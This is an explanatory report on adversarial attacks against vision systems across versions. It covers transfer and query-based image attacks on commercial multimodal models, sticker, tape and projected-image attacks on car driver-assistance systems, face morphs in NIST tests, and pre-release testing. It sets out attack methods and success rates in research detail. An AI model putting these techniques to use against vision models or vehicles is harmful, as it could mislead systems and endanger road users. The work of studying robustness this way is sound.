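| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 70% | 16/255 | 100 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 16/255 | 100 | Zhao and colleagues |
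| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | – | 16/255 | 100 | Li and colleagues |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 49% | 57% | 16/255 | 100 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 85% | 16/255 | 100 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 16/255 | 100 | Zhao and colleagues |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 16/255 | 100 | Zhao and colleagues |

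Small differences between rows mean little, because with 100 pairs a success rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 50%. The choice of pictures also matters. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 pairs, M-Attack's success rate fell from 40% to 28% on GPT-6 Astra and from 88% to 72% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. M-Attack-V2's success rate on Astra fell from 60% to 53%.

Results also vary between repeated runs. The paper gives success rates for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna of 76% in one table and 58% in another, with the same stated settings. Some of this variation may arise because the commercial models were left on their default random sampling, so they can describe the same picture differently each time. A gap of less than about 20 percentage points between two versions in different studies is therefore weak evidence that robustness changed.

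### Did GPT and Claude move in opposite directions?

The changes in GPT and Claude are much larger than that. But the three studies differ in several ways, so we should first check whether differences in protocol could explain these changes.

Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack on both GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra in one paper. They report success rates on GPT-5 of 98%, 96% and 93% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The rate on GPT-6 Astra was 40% at low effort, so longer reasoning can't explain the fall.

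They did change the judge, however. GPT-4o rated the descriptions from GPT-5 and earlier models, while GPT-6.1 Sol rated those from the newer ones. A stricter judge would lower the scores, but with this same judge M-Attack reached 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 95% on Grok 4.7. The keyword check points the same way. GPT-6 Astra mentioned at least one of the target's keywords for 51% of the pictures and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 91%. (Some matches are accidental, since even an attack that almost never succeeds gets about 14% by this measure.)

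The more vulnerable family also changed, from GPT to Claude. M-Attack's success rate was 95% on GPT-4o and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the old judge, and 40% on GPT-6 Astra and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 under the new judge. A judge that was simply stricter or more lenient would have moved both families' rates in the same direction.

M-Attack-V2 shows the same rise in attack success for Claude, from 67% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. These attacks, at least, transferred better to newer Claude models and worse to newer GPT models.

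The 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much less certain. It would mean that Claude became harder to fool after version 3.7 and then far easier, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's study has no Claude model in common with the other two. The studies do overlap on GPT-5, where M-Attack scores 96% in one and 93% to 98% in another. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because an attack that works on nearly every picture will still score highly on a somewhat harder test.

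Image size and the choice of judge are unlikely causes, since Li and colleagues also used 224 by 224 pixel images and GPT-4o as the judge. The setup of M-Attack is a more likely cause. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe its surrogates only as an "ensemble". Its step size can also matter a lot. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, Zhao and colleagues got 46% with a small step and 87% with one four times as large.

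Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results for smaller budgets also contain what looks like a copying error. Of the 24 figures they give for VISTA at 4/255 and 8/255 on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23 are identical to those Li and colleagues had published for M-Attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their results at 16/255 don't repeat Li and colleagues' numbers, but the apparent error is a reason to treat the whole study with more caution.

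Smaller budgets help to separate versions when 16/255 is enough to fool almost every model. These are M-Attack's success rates from Li and colleagues for the older model in each family and from Zhao and colleagues for the newer one:

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 23% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 47% | 88% |

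The drop for GPT appears at every budget. Gemini's results have hardly changed despite the change of judge, which also suggests that the judge had little effect. Current models differ widely at the smallest budget, 4/255, where M-Attack-V2 succeeds 57% of the time on Grok 4.7, 20% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 13% on GPT-6 Astra.

Turning on reasoning made little difference in Li and colleagues' tests. M-Attack succeeded 37% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35% on its thinking variant, and 78% and 81% on the corresponding variants of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Li and colleagues suggest that the variants share vision components and reason only in text. Zhao and colleagues describe cases where o3 noticed something odd, zoomed in on it, and still gave a description close to the target.

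### An unfamiliar encoder can look like a robust one

The fall in attack success from GPT-5 to GPT-6 could mean that the newer models withstand attack better, but a transferred attack can also fail because the new model processes pictures differently from the surrogates.

Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic for a unit that adds up its inputs shows how. If the tested model's answer depends on such a unit, an attacker who knows the signs of its $n$ weights, each of size $m$, can shift the sum by $\epsilon m n$. An attacker who has only a surrogate uses the surrogate's signs instead. If these agree with the model's signs for a share $q$ of the pixels, the harmful moves outnumber the helpful ones by $q-(1-q)$, so

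$$\frac{\text{shift from the transferred attack}}{\text{shift from the fitted attack}}=\frac{\epsilon m n\,(2q-1)}{\epsilon m n}=2q-1$$

Suppose, in an invented example, that the signs agree for 60% of pixels in the old version and 52% in the new one. The transferred attack then has 20% of the fitted attack's effect on the old version and 4% on the new one. If 10% of that effect is enough to change the answer, the old version fails and the new one passes. But the two versions are equally fragile, because $q$ does not affect an attacker who has the weights. Real encoders are more complex than simple sums, but they can differ from a surrogate in the same way.

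Zhao and colleagues' search for good surrogates shows how large this effect can be. They ran M-Attack-V2 with different pairs of encoders, which cut a picture into square patches. Both encoders in a pair used the same patch size, and the budget was always 16/255.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two DINOv2 models, patches of 14 pixels | 91% | 5% | 81% |
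| Two CLIP models, patches of 14 pixels | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP models, patches of 16 pixels | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP models, patches of 32 pixels | 79% | 70% | 59% |

A tester who used only the first pair of surrogates would conclude that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost immune, but with the last pair, Claude is easier to fool than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tested models were the same in every row, so the change in order must come from the surrogates. If a company replaced one encoder with another that differed as much as Claude's seems to differ from GPT-4o's, a test with an unsuitable surrogate could show a very large gain in robustness that would not appear in an attack using surrogates suited to the new encoder.

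VISTA's results on Claude Sonnet 4.6 also suggest that the 9% isn't due to robustness. With the same budget as M-Attack, VISTA succeeded 64% of the time when it questioned only Qwen3-VL and 70% when it questioned Claude itself. Much of Claude's apparent resistance had come from attacks that changed the wrong parts of the picture. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed the step that uses a model's answers to decide where to change the picture, success dropped from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5.

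Researchers can directly compare transferred and white-box attacks on open models, whose weights are available. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked models that match pictures to captions, including the open model ALBEF. Their wider set of targets includes small GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models. When they ran PGD on ALBEF itself, with a perturbation budget of only 2/255, it lost 57% of the caption matches it had previously got right. It lost 8% when the pictures were altered using TCL, a similar model, and 2% when they were altered using CLIP. A tester who had only CLIP would therefore have concluded that ALBEF was nearly unaffected.

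Ren and colleagues' own attack also changes one word of the caption. It broke 95% of ALBEF's correct matches when computed on ALBEF, but 22% when computed on CLIP. With ALBEF as the surrogate, the attack broke 53% of an ordinary CLIP model's correct matches, compared with 52% for FARE and 65% for TeCoA, two versions of CLIP trained to withstand attack. In this transfer test, adversarial training seemed useless or even harmful, probably in part because training on attacked images doesn't protect against altered text.

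A filter in front of the model could have the same effect as an unfamiliar encoder. Zhao and colleagues cleaned the pictures with an image generator before passing them to GPT-4o. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 99% of the time without this step, 72% after light cleaning, and 7% after heavy cleaning, which comes close to redrawing the picture. An outside tester sees only the complete service and couldn't tell such a filter from a better encoder. The distinction matters because such a filter may fail against an attacker with full access, as Kurakin and colleagues reported of the type of filter that won the 2017 competition.

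GPT-6 could have a different encoder, a new filter, some real robustness, or a mixture of these. The improved attacks suggest that real robustness is not the whole explanation. On GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 40% with M-Attack to 60% with M-Attack-V2, and to 73% when Zhao and colleagues added two more surrogates. On GPT-6 Luna, it rose from 24% to 76% and then to 83%. None of these attacks used OpenAI's weights, so one that did would probably succeed more often.

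The 73% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what the best attacker could achieve. It is still well below the 100% that M-Attack-V2 reached on GPT-5, so an attacker limited to transfer attacks faces a harder task than before. This benefits a company worried about ordinary misuse, even if the encoder is as fragile as its predecessor. The benefit may not last, because the next open model might be a good surrogate.

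### Attacks that question the model directly

An attacker can avoid surrogates by learning from the model's answers. Square Attack normally needs the model's score for each label, which these services don't provide. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces a substitute for these scores.

Asking the model how confident it is doesn't work well. When asked to rate from 1 to 100 how sure it was that a picture contained a dog, Qwen2.5-VL answered almost only 0, 5 or 95, so a small improvement in the attack didn't show. The attack instead shows the model two altered pictures and asks which is less likely to contain the dog. It changes a random square, keeps the new picture if the model picks it, and repeats this for up to 1,000 queries.

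They checked these answers against Qwen's internal scores. The model sometimes chose the wrong picture, but only when the two were nearly equal. It more often rejected a useful change, which slows the attack but doesn't misdirect it.

The test used 57 ImageNet pictures that every model recognised before the attack. An attack succeeded if the model then answered that the object was not in the picture. Getting that answer is easier than making the model describe a chosen target. The perturbation budget was 32/255, twice that of M-Attack. The transferred attack used three CLIP models, and the last column shows the better result from the two query-based approaches.

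| Model | Queries only | Transfer only | Transfer, then queries | Better of the two with queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% | 66.7% |

GPT-5 mini was harder to fool than GPT-4o mini in every column. But with 57 pictures, the 95% confidence intervals for the last column are wide: 88% to 99% for GPT-4o mini and 73% to 91% for GPT-5 mini. The gap is seven pictures. Both models saw the same pictures, so a paired comparison is possible, and it gives a probability of between 2% and 7% that chance alone would produce a gap this large. (The range reflects the unknown number of pictures that only the older model withstood.)

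The gap between the two models was largest with the transferred attack, at 21 points, and narrowed to about 12 in the last column, so part of GPT-5 mini's advantage seems to come from being less like the surrogates. But it also did better with queries alone, 35.1% versus 50.8%, and its difference from CLIP can't explain that. This is some evidence of a real improvement, although it could also mean that GPT-5 mini gives less useful answers when asked to compare two pictures.

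The three Claude models show no trend. Their rates in the last column correspond to 36, 34 and 38 of 57 pictures, and the models differ in size as well as generation. Testing by transfer alone can again be misleading. Only 31.6% of the transferred pictures fooled Claude Opus 4, but the rate rose to 64.9% when the attacker continued from them with queries. Claude Haiku 3.5 was easier to fool by queries alone than by transfer.

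Zhang and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were so vulnerable to transferred attacks because their encoders closely resemble open CLIP models. M-Attack's success rates of over 90% on most OpenAI models up to GPT-5 are consistent with that explanation. The fall with GPT-6 could then reflect a change of encoder, but outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's models to check.

Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models in a family can be easier to attack by queries. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-VL, where queries alone fooled the 3-billion-parameter model 5.3% of the time, the 7-billion model 21.0% and the 72-billion model 47.4%. There is little evidence from other families. Queries alone fooled the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model 26.3% of the time and the 90-billion model 28.1%, a difference of one picture.

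The smallest Qwen model has a low score because it compares pictures poorly. It always picked the first of the two, even when the researchers swapped them, so the attacker learned nothing from its answers. Transferred pictures, however, fooled it 66.6% of the time. The larger Qwen models are more vulnerable to this attack largely because their answers more reliably reveal which picture works. Their encoders are not necessarily more fragile.

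A new version could therefore become easier to attack through its public interface because it is better at answering questions about pictures. A company could counter this by training the model to refuse such comparisons, or by detecting users who send hundreds of nearly identical pictures. Either measure would lower the success rate of query attacks, but the model would remain just as vulnerable to a picture prepared without querying it.

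## Tests of driver-assistance and face-recognition systems

Unlike someone who sends a picture to GPT or Claude, who controls every pixel and can read the answer, a tester of a driver-assistance system can only put something beside the road, drive past it and watch the dashboard. Researchers have fooled several generations of driver-assistance systems this way but have hardly ever tried the same attack on a system and its successor. The evidence on successive versions of face-recognition software is better. Over seven years, software from five leading developers became much more accurate but stayed about as easy to fool with photographs that blend two people's faces.

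### From a bare model to a working system

A laboratory test usually gives one finished picture to one model. In a car, the picture comes from a camera with its own exposure and resolution, and the model receives many frames of the same sign as the car approaches it. Other software may track the sign across frames, keep it in memory once it is out of view, or check it against radar or a map before the car shows a speed limit or brakes. Any of these steps can stop an attack that works on the model alone. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work on attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but could still have no effect on a complete driving system.

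A manufacturer can change a car's camera, vision model or surrounding software separately, sometimes without mentioning the change in the update notes. A newer car may therefore resist an attack that fooled an older one even if its vision model is no more robust.

### Altered traffic signs and four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of cars on sale. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to try to keep the cars from detecting them. The cars are four of these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four, and call them C1 to C4.

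The team used three published attacks: RP₂ (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). These were the only sign-hiding sticker attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests. None of the code was public, so the team rebuilt all three. They computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, because they had no access to the cars' software.

The team ran the tests on a car park roof on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph and starting about 50 metres from the sign. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (C2 does both), which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. The team tested each combination three times. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

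Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three drives, and the other 28 failed on all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the original papers. Both successes were on C2's stop-sign recognition, one with RP₂ computed on Faster R-CNN and one with SIB computed on YOLOv5. When the surrogates were swapped, neither attack worked. FTE had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars here.

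The 28 failures are weaker evidence than the two successes, because an attack that fails in all three trials could have a true success rate as high as 63% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by all five brands, including the one they didn't test, and assumes that each brand uses the same system in all its models.

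### A memory for signs

While investigating why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues found that three of the cars keep signs in memory after they are out of view. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, took it away, waited up to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still behaved as if the sign were there, but C1 did not. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections across frames, typically stops tracking an object within three seconds after it disappears.

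With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed during the whole approach, because one brief detection is enough for the car to store it. An attacker who wants the car to see a fake sign has to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into $n$ distance ranges and compute

$$\text{sign stays hidden}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{\,m/n}\qquad\qquad\text{fake sign gets in}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^{m/n}$$

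Here $h_i$ is the share of frames in range $i$ in which the attack hides a real sign, and $a_i$ is the share in which the model accepts a fake one. The number of chances to store a sign is $m=d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance at which the model can first detect the sign, $v$ is the car's speed, and $t$ is the shortest time needed to store the sign.

Suppose a car has five such chances. An attack that hides the sign 80% of the time at each chance has a $0.8^5$, or 33%, probability of hiding it all five times. A fake sign that the model accepts 20% of the time at each chance has a $1-0.8^5$, or 67%, probability of being accepted at least once.

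Wang and colleagues then printed the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors on published detectors, and applied the formula:

| Attack | White-box, average over distances | White-box, with memory | Transferred, average over distances | Transferred, with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

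RP₂ drops so far in the white-box test because it hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, although it almost always worked beyond 20 metres. SIB also has a version that creates fake signs. Without memory, the white-box hiding attack looked about three times as effective as the fake sign. With memory, the fake sign is more effective, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding.

The formula probably exaggerates both effects because it treats each chance to detect a sign as independent. A detector that misses a sign at one moment is likely to miss it at the next, so hiding signs is easier and fake signs are less effective than the formula implies.

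Memory of signs also can't be the main reason all four cars did so well, because C1 has no such memory and withstood every attack, while C2 has it and is the only car that any attack fooled. Differences between the cars' models and the surrogates would explain the attacks' failures at least as well.

If a manufacturer added memory to an otherwise unchanged system, the new version would look more robust in a test with hidden signs but less robust in a test with fake ones.

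### An altered speed limit on two Mobileye cameras

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) presents the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. A year later, the security company McAfee came closer to comparing versions.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both used a camera system from Mobileye with the EyeQ3 chip. The researchers designed four stickers that made their own classifier misread a 35 mph sign, and the stickers also fooled the Teslas. They then removed stickers to see when the attack failed. A single piece of black tape about two inches long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the car read 85 mph.

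One Tesla then began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. This happened only with the first version of Tesla's traffic-aware cruise control, and only when the driver switched it on by tapping a lever twice.

McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, which did not appear to be vulnerable. Mobileye had told McAfee that more recent versions handled these cases. The result is evidence that one known fault was gone, but McAfee calls its testing of the newer camera "very limited". The tape attack was also transferred from the older camera, where it had been found by trial and error. Nobody repeated the process of adding and removing stickers on the newer vehicle to look for a different weakness.

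Carmakers can also make such an attack harmless without improving the camera. Fortune (2020) noted that they were adding maps with the correct speed limits. A car that followed the map's limit would keep to 35 mph even if its vision model still read the sign as 85.

Identifying a vision system's successor can be hard, as it is with Tesla. McAfee reported that the newest Teslas in early 2020 no longer used Mobileye's technology and did not seem to recognise traffic signs. By 2023, Wang and colleagues' list of cars that recognise signs included the Model 3. Comparing a 2016 Tesla with a 2023 one would therefore mean comparing two companies' vision systems.

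### Projected images on two generations of Tesla hardware

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested whether cars with advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) treat pictures of objects as real objects. These "phantoms" differ from ordinary adversarial examples because the attacker doesn't have to change any pixels to suit a particular model. The camera system correctly recognises a stop sign or a person, but the car wrongly acts as if the object were really there.

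*Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a Wired article reprinted by Ben-Gurion University, describes the university's tests of two Tesla hardware versions. In early 2020, the team projected human figures onto a road at night and made a Tesla Model X with Hardware 2.5 stop for one. They later switched to Hardware 3, then the newest version, and the car stopped for a stop sign hidden in an advertisement on a screen. A sign shown for 0.42 seconds fooled the car reliably, while an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye 630, a separate warning device.

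The newer hardware thus still had the weakness. The team attacked the older hardware with a projected image of a person and the newer hardware with a stop sign on a screen, so the results can't be used to tell whether the weakness became smaller. To compare the two, a tester could show both cars the same sign for different lengths of time and record the shortest time that works on each.

The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could have shown that nothing solid was ahead. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, report that the car acted on the camera's detection instead. They suspect it was deliberately designed to brake if any sensor detects an obstacle. Charlie Miller, who worked on vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, told Wired that the attack would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars, because they also measure distance with lasers (lidar).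 Nassi's team didn't test such cars. Nassi replied that a system will probably have some accidents if it ignores whatever its other sensors don't confirm.

Adding sensors therefore doesn't necessarily make a new version more robust. The effect depends on how the software handles conflicting sensor readings, which the manufacturer can change without modifying the vision model.

### How light, distance and printing weaken an attack

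Printed attacks often do much worse outdoors than on a computer. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured several of the reasons with a fixed indoor scene and a patch made to stop YOLOv3 from detecting the objects in it. They repeated each change digitally for comparison:

- Turning the patch by up to 40 degrees about two of its axes made little difference, but it stopped working beyond 20 degrees about the third.
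- A patch covering 30% of the image's width suppressed far more detections than one covering 12%.
- In bright light that overexposed the picture, the printed patch lost its effect completely, while the digital one worked at every brightness.
- Under coloured light, the detector's average precision was 0.40 with the printed patch but only 0.14 in the closest digital imitation, so the digital test made the attack look much stronger than it was.

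Adversarial patches are less effective at a distance because they cover too few pixels. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed two-metre decals for the roofs of vehicles photographed from the air. Each pixel of the aerial picture covers 5.6 cm of ground, so the decal is only about 36 pixels wide and the camera blurs any detail finer than a pixel.

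They also printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which ones their printer could reproduce. In simulation, restricting the decals to those colours made the attack stronger on three of six segmentation models. They detected no effect from printed decals, but the test was too small to show that the decals don't work. It ruled out only success rates above 13.3%, and the rate in simulation was 12.1%.

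On the road, limits on distance leave an attacker little time. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes a poster laid on the road that makes a detector report an object that isn't there. In recorded street scenes, it worked best at 9 to 10 metres. Any closer, the camera may not capture the whole poster, and further away the poster is too small. A car at 30 mph covers ten metres in three quarters of a second. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) also found that its printed traffic signs worked less well at greater distances. These signs were only A4 size, so a full-size sign should work from further away.

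Other recent attacks did better. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for camouflage on a 1:18 scale model of a car, lower than in its simulator. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patches on a phone screen made a test vehicle steer left, straight on or right as the attacker chose. It completed the planned sequence at both test locations. The researchers had optimised the patches over changes in brightness, contrast, size and blur, using the averaging method described earlier. Physical conditions make attacks harder, but an attacker who prepares for them can sometimes overcome them, at least on a research vehicle.

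Some common measures also exaggerate the danger. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that average precision can drop to nearly zero even though the detector still finds every pedestrian. This happens when a patch makes the detector draw several small boxes around parts of a person instead of one large box. A car would still brake for the small boxes. The researchers count an attack as successful only if no box overlaps the pedestrian. By this measure, their attack had a success rate of at most 52% on detectors it wasn't made for.

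They also report that patches made with pictures about 600 pixels in size work poorly on pictures of 1,200 pixels or more. A new car with a sharper camera could therefore resist an old patch even if its detector had not changed. To rule this out, a tester would have to make new patches at the new resolution.

### What a handful of cars can establish

A single attack that works reliably proves that a particular car was vulnerable on the day of the test. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether the car's successor is more robust. No published test seems to have adapted an attack to two successive versions of the same commercial driving system. The research vehicles used in 2025 and 2026 can't provide that comparison, because they don't run the software in cars on sale.

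Time is one obstacle to comparing versions on the road. Wang and colleagues took more than two hours per car to drive past 14 signs three times each. They estimate that 30 drives per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change too much for a fair comparison. Testing two versions would double the work, and refitting the stickers by trial and error on each car would add far more.

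Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Testers can't read a car's software, so they depend on transferred attacks, and the results are as hard to interpret as those for GPT and Claude. Keeping C1 to C4 anonymous protects the companies and their customers, but it also prevents outside researchers from retesting C2 after an update to see whether the two successful attacks still work. The manufacturer could easily do this, since it has both versions of the software and Wang and colleagues' report of the fault.

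### Masks and photographs in NIST's tests

Face recognition is easier to follow over time because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs many developers' software on the same pictures. One of its evaluations covers presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photograph up to the camera or wears a mask. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, September 2023) reports the results. The software had to decide whether a face was genuine using only ordinary pictures or video, with no special sensor.

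Forty-five developers submitted 82 programs to NIST's evaluation of passive presentation attack detection, according to ID Tech Wire's *ID R&D Outperforms in NIST’s Passive Presentation Attack Detection Evaluation*. Mei Ngan of NIST said that some programs caught two or three types of attack but none caught every type, according to Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*.

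NIST withheld the details of several attacks, which makes it harder for developers to train their next versions on the exact test. *Understanding NIST FATE Presentation Attack Detection (PAD)*, by the face-recognition vendor Paravision, explains that NIST's report describes only the attack types that several developers detected well, such as flexible silicone masks. This was the first round, so it gives no trend, but a later round with the same attacks could be a fair test of progress against them.

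### Morphed photographs and seven years of repeat submissions

A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces so that face recognition matches it to both. If a passport office accepts one, two people can use the same passport. Morphs are deliberate attacks on a vision system, though they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense because they are also meant to fool human officials. NIST has tested them for years.

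In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* described results that Ngan had presented for five developers: Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. Over seven years, their programs became much less likely to miss a match between two pictures of the same person, but only slightly less vulnerable to morphs, if at all. The most accurate programs are still highly vulnerable.

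This may be because many such programs turn each picture into a list of numbers and accept a match if the angle between two lists is small enough. As an invented example, suppose that the lists for different people are at right angles, which gives a similarity of 0, and that the program accepts anything above 0.4. A morph halfway between two people is 45 degrees from each, so its similarity to both is 0.71 and the program accepts it as a match for either. Now suppose a new version raises the similarity of two badly lit pictures of the same person from 0.35 to 0.6. The program misses fewer genuine matches, but the morph still scores 0.71. To reject it, the operator would have to raise the threshold above 0.71, and the program would then reject the badly lit pictures too.

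NIST is more positive about software made specifically to detect morphs, which is a separate product. In *FATE MORPH Part 4B*, Ngan and Grother (2025) advise organisations on using this software, and they state in the abstract that some detectors are now accurate enough to be useful in practice. Some detectors examine only the suspect picture, while others compare it with a second picture of the person. NIST ranks detectors by the share of morphs they miss when they wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs, and groups the results by set of pictures.

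Grouping the results matters when a developer submits a new version, because NIST keeps adding morphs made with new techniques, most recently two that use diffusion models. If the new detector has a worse average than the old one, the morphs may be harder to detect, so the fair comparison is between the two versions on the same set. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page lists a detector called secunet-004 as the latest addition, in January 2026, so at least some developers submit new versions.

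NIST's morphs are fixed and not tailored to any particular program. Poor results for the five face-recognition developers are therefore quite reliable, since an attacker who adjusted each morph to the program could only do better. Good results for morph detectors are less reliable, because an attacker with a copy of a detector could keep adjusting a morph until the detector accepted it, for example with the random squares of Square Attack. A detector that catches nearly all of NIST's morphs might miss most of the adjusted ones.

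Ngan and Grother say that an authority can significantly reduce the threat from morphs by taking the photograph itself, because the applicant then can't submit a morph. That protection doesn't depend on which version of the software the authority uses.

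## Developers' testing before release

A developer has the weights of both the old and new versions, so it can compare their robustness directly, which outside testers can rarely do. The leading AI companies publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, with each major release. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used these cards to compare versions on several attacks, including instructions hidden in web pages and on screens. But neither OpenAI's tests of image input nor Anthropic's list of tests includes an attack that alters an image's pixels to make the model misread it.

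### How a pre-release test runs

Suppose a company wants to replace the model that recognises road signs in its cars. A sound adversarial test would go through these steps in order:

1. State the threat model. Here the attacker may cover up to a fifth of a stop sign with stickers and wants the camera to miss it from 5 to 50 metres away.
2. Give the testers access. They need the weights of both models and also the complete system, because its tracking and memory can block an attack or make it worse.
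3. Fix the effort. Each version gets the same number of stickers, restarts and search steps, and the same number of working days from people who may redesign the attack.
4. Choose the baseline, which should be an exact copy of the version now in the cars, with the same settings.
5. Write down a stopping rule before seeing any results. For example, testing ends when doubling the effort breaks no more than one further sign in a hundred, and the company delays the release if the new version fails more often than the old one.
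6. Fix the failures by retraining the model or changing the software around it, but keep some of the successful stickers out of the training.
7. Retest. The testers refit the attack to the repaired model, try the stickers they held back, and check accuracy on unaltered signs again.

In an invented example, the attack hides 60 of 200 signs from the old version and 44 from the new one. The company retrains the new version on those 44 stickers, and when the testers try them again, only 6 still work. The testers then make new stickers for the retrained model and hide 36 signs. The number to compare with the old version's 60 is 36, not 6, because the retrained model had already seen the earlier stickers in training.

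The stopping rule matters most when no trial succeeds. If all $n$ independent trials fail, the true success rate could be as high as $1-0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, which is about 1% after 300 trials but 19% after 14.

Repeated attempts at the same task are a separate matter. System cards often give one success rate per attempt and another for many attempts at each task, because real attackers can try again. If $p_s$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds on task $s$, and attempts are independent, the expected share of $S$ tasks that an attacker breaks within $k$ attempts is

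$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big[1-(1-p_s)^k\Big]$$

Two models tested on the same ten tasks can have the same average attack success rate, 1% per attempt, but differ in how many tasks an attacker eventually breaks. If the first model has a 1% chance of failing per attempt on each task, 200 attempts at each will break about nine of them. If the second has a 10% chance of failing on one task and none on the rest, the same number of attempts will break only one.

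### Image tests in the published reports

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, describes an early test. OpenAI turned harmful text requests that its models were supposed to refuse into screenshots, to see whether the model would comply with them. It reported that the model and a separate refusal system together refused every request in one such set. The screenshots were ordinary pictures of text, and the test did not search for small changes that would make the model misread an image. OpenAI had no earlier released version to compare with.

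The approach has changed little. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the vision test consists of disallowed requests that combine text and pictures. The score is the share of safe responses, so a model could get a perfect score and still misidentify altered images. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

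OpenAI also warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it launched. The "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the comparison may differ from the model first released under that name. Using later versions is reasonable for helping people decide whether to switch today, but it makes it hard to track robustness over time from successive cards. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across cards because the data and the grading programs change.

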